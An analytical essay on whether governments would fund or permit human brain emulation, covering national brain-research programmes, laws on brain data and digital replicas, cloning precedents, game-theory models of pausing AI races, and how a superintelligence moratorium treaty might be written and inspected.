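In the United States, people close to power hold opposite views on uploading. Elon Musk has suggested that brain implants might one day let people store their memories and download them into a robot. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has campaigned against transhumanism for years. Vice President J. D. Vance, a convert to Catholicism, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. He also said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI, since China might carry on. A large emulation programme would probably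 split Trump's coalition, with evangelical voters and Bannon on one side and technology investors on the other.

The Russian government has publicly sided with the Orthodox Church. A decree that Putin signed in 2022 lists the priority of the spiritual over the material among the country's traditional values. In 2015 Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist close to Putin who leads the Kurchatov Institute, warned the upper house of parliament that biotechnology could produce a "service human", a subspecies with limited self-awareness bred to obey. He was speaking about genetics, but the description also fits an emulated worker well. Russian leaders are still interested in long life. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might make people younger and perhaps even immortal. Xi replied that some people expected humans to reach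 150 this century. Both were talking about healthier bodies, and neither mentioned uploading.

China's leaders have been willing to override Confucian custom when it suits them. In 1956 Mao Zedong and other senior officials signed a pledge to be cremated, and the state then spent decades pushing cremation on families who believed in burying the dead whole. Xi now speaks of combining Marxism with traditional Chinese culture, so the Party can draw on either to justify a policy. The Party's demand that technology stay under human control is the teaching most likely to affect uploading, and officials would expect to decide for themselves whether an upload counts as human.

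Religious authorities in the Gulf have a similar relationship with their rulers. The Saudi king appoints the country's Council of Senior Scholars, and when he decided in 2017 to let women drive, most of its members found no religious obstacle, although clerics had opposed the change for years. The UAE created its own fatwa council in the same year. If a Gulf monarch wanted to join an emulation programme, his jurists would probably accept the argument from necessity, and if he didn't, they could cite the ruling on cloning as a reason to stay out.

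Indian politicians often claim that ancient India anticipated modern science. In 2014 Prime Minister Narendra Modi cited the elephant-headed god Ganesha as evidence that ancient Indians practised plastic surgery. A government that makes such claims could call uploading a form of rebirth and celebrate it as easily as it could cite Vedanta to reject it. In Japan, the roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in the 1970s that robots share in the Buddha-nature, and a temple in Kyoto has had an android preacher since 2019. But neither Japanese example involves copying a person, and Japanese families with household altars may care as much about the proper place of the dead as Chinese families do.

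Europe is where a doctrine could most clearly bind a government against its will. The German constitution forbids even a unanimous parliament to abolish the article on dignity. A German chancellor who had agreed to an emulation programme could therefore lose in court to a single donor, or to a lawyer who persuaded the judges that an emulation had rights.

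## What states fund and regulate in brain research and digital copies of people

Governments have spent billions on brain research since 2013, and they have begun to write laws on brain data and digital imitations of people. These decisions cost money or bind companies, so they are better evidence of what a government tolerates than a president's remark to reporters. But they are only indirect evidence about mind uploading, because none of the large state programmes aims to emulate a particular person. No parliament seems to have voted on uploading, and no court has had to decide whether an emulation has rights.

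### National brain programmes

| Programme | Years | Declared aims | Emulating a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative, United States | Since 2013 | Research tools, treatments for brain disorders | Absent |
| Human Brain Project, European Union | 2013–2023 | At first a simulated human brain, later shared tools and data | Simulating a generic brain was the central aim until scientists revolted |
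| EBRAINS, European Union | Since 2019 | Brain atlases, data and simulation software | Absent |
| China Brain Project | Since 2021 | How cognition works, brain disorders, brain-inspired AI | Absent |
| Brain/MINDS 2.0, Japan | Since 2024 | Dementia drugs, diagnosis, a "digital brain" | Absent, because the "digital brain" is not a copy of a person |

The BRAIN Initiative belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists among its large projects an atlas of cell types, maps of the brain's connections and tools for reaching particular kinds of cell. The mapping programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, comes closest to emulation. Its teams are working out how to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The NIH wants this map in order to find treatments, but anyone who wanted to emulate a mouse would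 need it too.

The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. It recovered to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Of that, $195 million came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose funding has now run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* describes an appeal by 150 organisations for $468 million to fill the gap. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists no Cures Act money in the House's bill for 2027. If Congress replaces none of that money, the initiative will have about $234 million, roughly a third of its 2023 budget.

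Congress has not settled the funding, and federal spending is frozen at last year's levels until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The NIH is still offering new grants, but with short deadlines. On 31 August it gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for around $1 million a year, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Congress fixed the Cures Act payments years in advance, so the cuts do not show hostility to brain mapping. But a government that saw brain mapping as the way to survive superintelligence would presumably have replaced the lost money.

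American intelligence agencies have also paid for brain mapping, but to help engineers build better machine learning systems. In 2016 their research arm, IARPA, began a programme called MICrONS to map the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and learn how the cortex computes.

China has made linking brain research to AI an official aim. The psychiatrist Lin Lu, in *China Brain Project*, summarises the programme as "one body two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are brain-inspired AI and the treatment of brain disorders. He gives a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan for the first 59 projects. The Asia Business Daily's *US-China Hegemony Competition, Now Spreading to the Brain?* cites 5 billion yuan over five years, from the journal *Science*. The figures may not conflict, because the lower one covers only the first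 phase. The Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A*, a 2016 interview, explains that China is investing in brain science because it serves both health care and new technology.

Chinese scientists are also mapping brains on a large scale. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* describes an international consortium, led by neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, that plans to map the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans. In Beijing, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have a 361-million-yuan building for mapping brain function and developing brain-inspired AI, according to Huairou Science City's *The Transdisciplinary Platform of Brain Functional Connectome and Brain-inspired Intelligence* (2024).

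The Chinese work that looks most like emulation comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In 2023 Jianfeng Feng's group there reported a "digital twin brain" with 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on about 14,000 graphics processors. The group took the large-scale wiring from MRI scans, in which a single point covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, and used software to fill in the rest, so the model contains nobody's memories. A government could fund a much bigger version without having to ask whether it had created a person.

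Japan has the only current programme centred on a "digital brain". Its predecessor, Brain/MINDS, mapped the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, from 2014 to 2024. OIST's *Digital Brain Project* describes the six-year successor, in which researchers combine data from several species to understand how brains work and to tackle psychiatric and neurological disorders. JST's *MEXT establishes a brain & neuroscience integration program* (2023) gives a budget of 9.3 billion yen and puts new dementia drugs first among the programme's aims. In Brain/MINDS 2.0's *From Program Supervisor*, one of the programme's advisers connects it to mental health in an ageing population.

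The individual projects are further from uploading than they sound. The Digital Brain Project lists a "human brain-body simulation" and a "micro-macro digital twin brain", but it models illnesses, and its other subjects include internet addiction, hallucinations and the build-up of abnormal proteins. The latest marmoset atlas, which Brain/MINDS (2026) released in February, combines ten brains to remove the peculiarities of any single animal. This suits medicine, where doctors need to know what is typical, but an emulation would have to preserve those peculiarities.

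### The revolt against a simulated human brain

Only the European Union has made a computer simulation of the human brain the central aim of a major public programme. When the Human Brain Project began in October 2013, the European Commission expected it to cost about €1.19 billion over ten years. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes its goal as a simulation with tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections. The project's director, the Lausanne neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years.

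Markram wanted to build a model of the brain from the bottom up. His researchers would measure samples of each type of neuron, infer how the types connect, and use statistical rules to fill in whatever nobody had measured. They would then run the whole model on a supercomputer and see whether it behaved like a brain. Even if this had worked, the model would not have reproduced any particular person's brain, so it would have lacked the individual memories and character that make an emulation useful to AI safety researchers or attractive to someone who wants to live for ever.

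On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project. They threatened not to apply for the project's money unless the Commission dealt with their complaints, according to The Scientist's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*. More than 500 people had signed the letter within three days, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and Grant's *Human Brain Project Addresses Detractors* later gave a count of more than 650.

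The critics had two main complaints. They found the project's management opaque, and they objected to its science. The three-person executive committee provoked the second complaint by deciding to cut research on cognition, including memory and attention, from the core of the project. The critics argued that simulation was premature because scientists did not yet know enough about the brain to model it usefully. Without a theory of what a circuit does, a modeller also has little to check the simulation against, since a model can produce realistic electrical rhythms without computing anything that a real brain computes.

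The critics of the Human Brain Project supported public spending on brain research. Their *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) calls understanding the brain a noble goal that deserves significant collective investment.

The project replied that the letter "saddened" its members. The reply, reprinted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, already describes the project's fundamental objective differently, as serving neuroscientists, doctors and computer scientists around the world. On 18 July the Commission said it was confident that the project would satisfy the objections, according to BBC News' *EC 'confident' in human brain project* (2014). This statement did not calm the critics. On 26 February 2015 the project's own board voted to disband the executive committee, and mediators recommended restoring the research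 on cognition, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports. By that December, the project's *Foresight Report on Future Neuroscience* (2015) was introducing it as an initiative in "medicine, neuroscience and computing".

In October 2015, Markram's group published a digital reconstruction of a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The human brain has nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without coming close to simulating a human brain. It had spent about €607 million, roughly half its advertised price, and €406 million of that came from the EU.

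The Human Brain Project left behind EBRAINS, a network that gives researchers access to brain atlases, data, supercomputers and simulation software. The European Commission granted it €38 million for 2024 to 2026, which per year is about a third of what the EU had paid for the Human Brain Project. EBRAINS supports models of individual people's brains. Doctors in France have tested such models to help surgeons find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. Each model divides the brain into fewer than 200 regions and describes each region with a few equations, so it can predict how a seizure spreads but cannot represent thoughts.

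The critics objected that the project was badly timed and badly managed. Religion and human dignity played no visible part in the public quarrel, so the dispute doesn't show that Europe rejected brain emulation on principle. The Commission had agreed to pay for a research instrument, which doesn't show that Europe was once willing to build an emulation either. The project employed ethicists to think about where the work might lead, but nobody had to decide what Europe would owe to a simulation that became conscious, because few of the scientists involved expected that to happen.

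The dispute is more useful as an example of how an international emulation programme might fail. The Human Brain Project had a large budget, more than a hundred partner institutions and a single ambitious goal, and it lost the support of much of its own field within a year. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. If the length of a moratorium depended on an emulation programme, that programme would need to recruit many of the scientists who signed the letter, or their students.

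### Avatars and implants

Two other policies are often mistaken for official support for uploading because of their wording. The Japanese government's Moonshot programme funds research with very ambitious goals. The first, which is worded much like transhumanist writing, is for people to be "free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time" by 2050.

The targets under it are more modest. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Moonshot Goal 1*, by 2030 one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars on one task as quickly and accurately as a single avatar. An avatar here is a robot or on-screen figure that someone controls remotely. By 2050, anyone who wishes should be able to raise their physical and mental abilities to the highest level. JST, the Japanese science agency that manages the research, explains in its own *Moonshot Goal 1* that the country has too few workers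 and wants elderly people and carers to be able to take part in more activities. Someone who controls a shop robot from home escapes some limits of body and space, but their brain stays in their body.

JST's illustrations go further. One text describes an "aesthetic sense stored in cyberspace" that engineers implant into users' brains, and JST also shows an artist who installs an expert's craftsmanship in her own brain. This would first require extracting the skill from the expert, which is a small part of what uploading requires. But the illustrations depict a hoped-for society rather than specify projects, and in each of them the information ends up in a living person's brain. Goal 1 is evidence that a Japanese government can adopt startling language about leaving the body behind without a scandal, but not that Japan would fund a plan in which the body dies.

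China's policy on brain–computer interfaces is much more practical. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), which seven government bodies issued, defines such an interface as "an information channel between the brain and machines". It calls for breakthroughs in the key technologies and for Chinese electrodes, chips and complete devices that match the best international standard by 2027, and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. It encourages uses in medicine, manufacturing and consumer goods and, according to the American research centre that translated it, in surveillance. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the policy as a bid for leadership in the field.

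Local governments are carrying out China's policy on brain-computer interfaces. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) reports that companies have taken 60% of the office space in Neuro Space, a Shanghai cluster, a year after it opened, and that they are supposed to produce major medical applications in 2027 and 2028. The army may be interested too. Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* reports that a Beijing AI laboratory led by a major general has been hiring for research on the interfaces since 2023.

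An emulation needs far more information than an interface. The implant made by the American company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. That is enough to move a cursor, because many neurons carry roughly the same signal about where the hand should go. But it reveals almost nothing about the connections between neurons, where most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored. Better interfaces could still help emulation a little, since researchers could compare the finished model with recordings from a living volunteer.

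Chinese officials also seem cautious about changing healthy people. Ethics guidelines from February 2024 favour brain-computer interfaces that restore lost abilities over those that enhance normal ones. An industrial policy conflicts with this caution because it aims to sell headsets to consumers. Neither document requires officials to decide whether a mind could leave the brain.

### What the law would make of an emulated volunteer

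Suppose a terminally ill scientist agrees to a brain scan, dies, and runs as an emulation in a state laboratory. Existing government rules would apply to her in odd ways.

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it protects | The emulated scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | No | People who use neurotechnology or are subject to it | No enforceable limit |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | People whose brain activity someone records | Untested |
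| EU data protection law | Yes | The living | Mostly not covered |
| EU AI Act | Yes | People affected by AI systems | Probably exempt while used only for research |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Yes | Users of services offered to the public | Not covered inside a laboratory |
| China's Civil Code and data law | Yes | The living and, through relatives, the dead | Relatives might have a claim |

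UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is the broadest of these. All 194 member states, including China, Russia, India, Japan and the European states, adopted it in November 2025, according to a brochure for UNESCO. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* says the recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, give patients fair access to treatment and prevent misuse by employers and companies. The process took six years, Smedley (2025) writes. The text is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out, and this made agreement easier. The United States has said it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, so the country with most of the leading AI developers may soon be outside even this agreement.

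Chile was the first country to put brain data in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled under it in favor of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment and then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The court ordered the company to delete his brain recordings. A complete scan would reveal more than any other brain data, so a Chilean judge might well want to protect it. But deletion, the remedy in Girardi's case, might amount to killing an emulation.

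European data protection law does not cover information about the dead, although member states can add their own rules. Because every existing scanning method destroys the brain, the scan would lose this protection almost as soon as it was complete. The AI Act would probably classify the emulation as an AI system, since its definition covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs what outputs to produce. However, the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. An emulated scientist who did only alignment research might therefore fall outside both laws, leaving the protection of human dignity in European constitutions as her only real defence.

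China regulates imitations of people more closely than most countries. Draft rules from December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and thinking to interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and barred providers from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom human-like agents before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The final rules may not have kept every clause, but the draft shows that regulators were thinking about lonely people who grow attached to a machine, rather than about the machine's interests.

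Chinese law gives the dead some protection through their families. Under the Civil Code, a spouse, child or parent can sue over harm to a dead person's likeness, reputation, privacy or remains. The data protection law lets close relatives ask to see, correct or delete a dead person's data unless that person arranged otherwise. The emulated scientist's son could perhaps ask the laboratory to delete her, and she would have no standing to object. The Code also lets a spouse, adult children and parents jointly donate the body of someone who never refused while alive. Legislators intended this clause for transplants and medical research, but read literally, it would also let a family donate a brain for emulation, even if the dead person had never heard of it.

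American law deals more with money. In California, a dead celebrity's heirs can sue anyone who puts an unauthorised digital replica of the celebrity in a film or recording. Both California and China treat the replica as a product that might harm its audience or belong to someone else.

None of these rules forbids emulation, but this does not show that governments would allow it. Legislators wrote the rules for headsets, chatbots and faked videos, and emulation does not exist yet. The rules are more useful as evidence of how officials tend to respond to something that resembles a person. So far, officials in very different countries have asked who might be deceived, who owns the data and who must consent.

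### Leaders who want to live longer

Before a military parade on 3 September 2025, a live Chinese state television broadcast picked up Putin and Xi, both 72, discussing organ transplants and living to 150, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and 'Immortality'* (2025).

The exchange is weak evidence of what the two leaders think about ageing, and even weaker evidence that they might welcome uploading, as some commentators suggest. It lasted less than a minute, and The Moscow Times reports that it ended with Xi laughing. The New York Times' *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* calls it banter. The words reached most of the world through interpreters, and the reports differ. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025), Xi's prediction applies only to people born this century, which would exclude him, while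 Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reports him saying that people could soon live to 150. Reuters carried the footage, as Oman Observer's *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025) shows, but later withdrew it at the Chinese broadcaster's demand, so Beijing was evidently not trying to announce a policy.

The conversation was about replacing organs to keep the body alive, not about mind uploading. Semafor notes that organ replacement would probably not work, because ageing affects the whole body. A ruler who hopes to stay in office has little to gain from a scan that kills him and produces a second person with his memories and ambitions. When asked about the conversation afterwards, Putin talked about modern medicine and did not mention computers.

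State spending is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes Russian grants for research on ageing, one of them worth up to €308,000, to Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist widely reported to be Putin's daughter. Saudi Arabia's Hevolution Foundation, established by royal order, announced in 2022 that it could spend up to $1 billion a year on extending healthy life. This money would pay for drugs and biology. If funding such work makes the sponsors want anything from AI, it is probably faster medical discovery, which is an argument against a pause.

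### How states behaved when cloning became possible

A government that supports medical neuroscience may still oppose running human minds on computers, just as Britain supported some uses of cloning and banned another. The British government had helped to fund the Scottish institute where Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. In 2001 Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, but that same year it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research.

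In 2005, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Hardly any government defended making cloned babies, but the states could not all agree on a text. The United States and Germany voted for the declaration. Britain, China, France, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea voted against it, mostly because the wording could also have condemned medical research on embryos. The split depended on whether a government had research it wanted to protect. It did not follow alliances or political systems, and it followed religion only loosely.

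Governments could treat emulation the same way, funding brain models as research tools and forbidding the step that creates a person. That step was easy to define for cloning, because a doctor has to put the embryo into a womb. Brain models have no such clear step, because researchers would add memory, then a simulated body, then run the model for an hour instead of a second, with a medical reason for each change.

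## Whether the purpose of a moratorium changes who would sign

Governments could halt frontier AI together without agreeing on the purpose of the halt. Their treaty might name mind uploading as its purpose, permit uploading research as an exception, or not mention uploading. The choice matters only if it changes some government's decision to sign, and whether it does depends on how a pause already compares, for that government, with racing to develop AI.

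### When pausing beats racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can sometimes be in a state's own interest, contrary to the usual objection that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition.

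The model has two states, a leader and a follower. Each decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it builds. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

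A state that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1

Here *p* is the state's chance of winning if both pause, which rises with its lead, and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A follower has a smaller *p*, so it must fear catastrophe more than a leader does before it will pause.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1), the formula implies that each will pause alongside the other if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Extinction would presumably meet that threshold. But for a state whose rival races anyway, the matching formula gives a threshold of 8.9. Thresholds like these separate the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe.

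| World | What the states do | Values of *C* in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, for equal states |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9, for equal states |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, for equal states |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning |

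A treaty with inspectors would help most in the Trust world, where both states prefer a joint pause and each holds back only because the other might cheat. The threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the uncertainty doubles or if the winner's advantage is cut to 0.7.

Much depends on the 15% risk estimate, which is based on surveys of AI researchers. A government that put the risk at 1% but still expected the same head start from racing would pause only if it thought catastrophe was about 38 times as bad as victory was good. Chinese policymakers who regard AI as governable, and an American president who calls the warnings a hoax, may well put the risk closer to 1% than to 15%. Persuading them that the risk is higher would probably do more for a moratorium than changing its wording.

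### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for a pause's purpose and assumes that pausing works. After both states pause, one of them builds superintelligence with no risk, so a pause in which nobody learned anything would have the same value as one that solved alignment. The model also has no penalty for delay, so a century-long pause is no worse than a six-month one. Both assumptions make a moratorium that waits for emulation look better than it should, because emulation might take a century and might fail.

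Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In a longer game, they expect a state to pause only until the extra safety from waiting is worth less than getting ahead of its rival. They also expect the room for a moratorium to shrink as more states become able to compete, and they note that a governing party facing an election may neglect the country's long-term interest.

Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The incident channel between the United States and China is better evidence of that fear.

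### An invented example

The calculation can include the purpose of a pause as one more number. All the values in this example are invented. Winning the race is worth 10 to a government, losing safely is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −40. A pause is worth 0 plus *V*, the value the government puts on the pause's purpose. If the government refuses the pause, the race continues, and the government has a 40% chance of winning.

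If a power puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = +2 from racing, so it refuses a pause with no stated purpose. At 12%, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = −0.8, so it accepts a pause when *V* is 0 but refuses one when *V* is −1, which is worse than racing.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of racing | *V* = −1 | *V* = 0 | *V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
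| 8% | +0.8 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 12% | −0.8 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 20% | −4.0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

With no stated purpose, the government is indifferent between signing and refusing at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each point of *V* lowers that threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The purpose therefore changes the decision only for governments whose estimates are near the threshold. A government that put the chance at 20% would sign even if it rather disliked the purpose, but at 5% it would sign only if *V* were above 2.

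The result also depends on how much a government minds losing. The government that saw a 5% chance of catastrophe also had a 55% chance of losing safely. If a safe loss were worth −5 instead of 0, it would expect −0.75 from racing and would now accept a pause with no stated purpose. A government that strongly fears losing therefore has a reason to sign if the treaty also stops its rival.

### What emulation would add or subtract

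A benefit or cost belongs in *V* only if it depends on signing. Governments already fund brain research in the hope of treating dementia and epilepsy, and they could continue without a treaty. Medical hopes would make *V* positive only if the moratorium sped up that research, for instance by freeing money, processors and skilled people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, cites a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. An emulation programme could do the same for AI researchers, but they are also the people best able to use a partial understanding of the brain to build a new kind of AI.

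Objections based on religion and human dignity would make *V* negative if signing made a government a sponsor of emulation. A minister can ignore emulation research in a foreign laboratory but would have to defend a treaty that named emulation as its goal.

Defence ministries would worry more about a rival getting fast, copyable workers first. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence and that armies will use digital warriors. It concludes that it matters a great deal who is uploaded first. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since a perfect memory and quick thinking are not enough to design a better mind. But generals planning for the worst would not need to be certain of superintelligence to take the risk seriously.

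The size of the advantage would depend on how much computing power an emulation needs. If each needed 20,000 H100s, which is within the range in the sceptical memo described earlier, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 900 emulations, equivalent to the staff of one research institute. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a much lower estimate by Carlsmith of 10^15 operations per second, or roughly one H100. At that rate, the same chips could have run about 18 million. However, Carlsmith's estimate is for matching the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, and a faithful copy of a particular person would probably need more.

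The first emulation might not give its owner much of an advantage, but cheap emulations would. Under a treaty with emulation as its purpose, governments would spend public money for decades to develop them. A government that expected to lead in brain science might put *V* above zero, while one that expected to follow might put it below zero. The same clause could therefore make one superpower more willing to sign and the other less willing.

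A suspicious government might also see emulation as an excuse to keep large computers and AI specialists ready for the treaty's collapse. That suspicion would be hard to dispel, because a genuine emulation programme would need both.

### Three ways to write the treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the closest thing to an existing text for a moratorium. It puts the United States and China on an Executive Council that could later admit other countries. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The preamble mentions preventing human extinction but doesn't specify a use for the time gained. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, however, the institute's leaders hope for human enhancement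 and give uploading as their example.

Negotiators could adapt this text in three ways.

| Draft | What it would do | What members would still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose draft | Keep the ban until emulated people exist and can help make AI safe | Whether an emulation is good enough, and what to do if none ever is |
| Exception draft | Ban superintelligence but license emulation research on inspected computers | Where emulation ends and AI development begins |
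| Plain draft | Ban superintelligence and leave emulation out | Whether the general rules forbid emulation |

The plain draft would not be neutral. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include an emulated scientist. They define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by search or learning. Fitting an emulation to brain recordings, which Zanichelli and colleagues note can take a lot of computing, would probably count, and the emulated scientist's own learning might too.

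Scher and colleagues also name connectomics and brain-inspired AI as fields that members might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their proposed ban on designing more efficient AI chips would keep brain emulation expensive. A government that wanted emulation could therefore inadvertently outlaw much of the work on it by signing the draft as written.

The exception would need little new wording, because the treaty's text already lets its technical body authorise activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, even above the training limit. But the United States and China could each veto an authorisation, so either could block the other's laboratory or demand concessions in return for its consent.

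### Inspecting an emulation laboratory

Inspectors would not know how large a computer to look for. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. At the low end, about 16 emulated people could run on hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025 and that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

An emulation that needed 20,000 H100s would have to run in a declared facility. But that many chips could complete a training run at the treaty's limit in about 14 hours, on the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for small clusters. Monthly visits would therefore be useless, and inspectors would have to monitor continuously what the chips were doing.

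In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. One way to separate them is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs far faster connections than running a finished model. An emulated brain spread over thousands of chips would probably need fast connections too, since distant neurons constantly exchange signals, so inspectors could not use this method in an emulation laboratory.

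Other inspection methods would be disturbing if the emulation were a person. The draft lets inspectors rerun a declared computation to check that its owner described it honestly, which could make an emulated scientist live through the same day twice. Developers must also hand over saved versions of a monitored model on request, which here would mean handing over a copy of her. A remote shutdown could stop her in the middle of a thought. A treaty could forbid these methods for emulations, but a government that wanted to cheat would then have a reason to call its AI an emulation.

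Inspectors might instead compare the running model with the brain scan it came from, which an ordinary AI system would not match. This check would work less well as an emulation learned and changed, or if engineers attached an AI system to part of an emulated brain.

### One rule, many reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, quote John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

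A cap on training runs could be a secondary end of this kind. One government might accept it for fear of extinction, another for fear of cyberattacks and a third to prevent mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues expect such a mix of motives, and write that some may support a halt even if they do not worry about misaligned AI. Under the plain draft, each government could keep its own reason. The exception draft would be slightly more demanding, because members would have to tolerate licensed emulation in other countries. Under the purpose draft, they would also have to endorse emulation as a goal, and some of them doubt that an upload would be a person.

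People can also agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, and disagree about many of its applications. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes this kind of agreement from agreement on particular practices. The American and Chinese position that AI should stay under human control is an abstract principle in this sense, whereas a moratorium needs agreement on particulars, such as a limit on training operations.

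Leaving out the reasons would cause trouble for members when something unforeseen came up. A government that had signed for fear of runaway AI might welcome a slow, well-behaved emulation. One that had signed to protect jobs would fear it, because an employer could copy such a worker. International law requires interpreters to read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, but "preventing superintelligence" doesn't make clear how to treat an emulation that thinks at the speed of a living person. Sunstein's main examples come from law, where a court can settle such a dispute, whereas the United States and China could only veto each other's readings.

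### How the moratorium would end

Critics of an open-ended pause argue that it would be unstable because companies would keep demanding an end date and each government would suspect the others of preparing to leave. Enforcement could also get harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the treaty's research ban failed to slow that trend, then after four years an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could match the original training limit in about nine days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends a halt but lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks.

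If a moratorium named emulation as its purpose, members would know what they were waiting for, but not how long they would have to wait. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, it is not clear that anyone will ever create a whole brain emulation. If emulation proved impossible, members would have a permanent ban that few of them had meant to sign. The country with the best emulation programme could also influence the end date by announcing success early or delaying the announcement.

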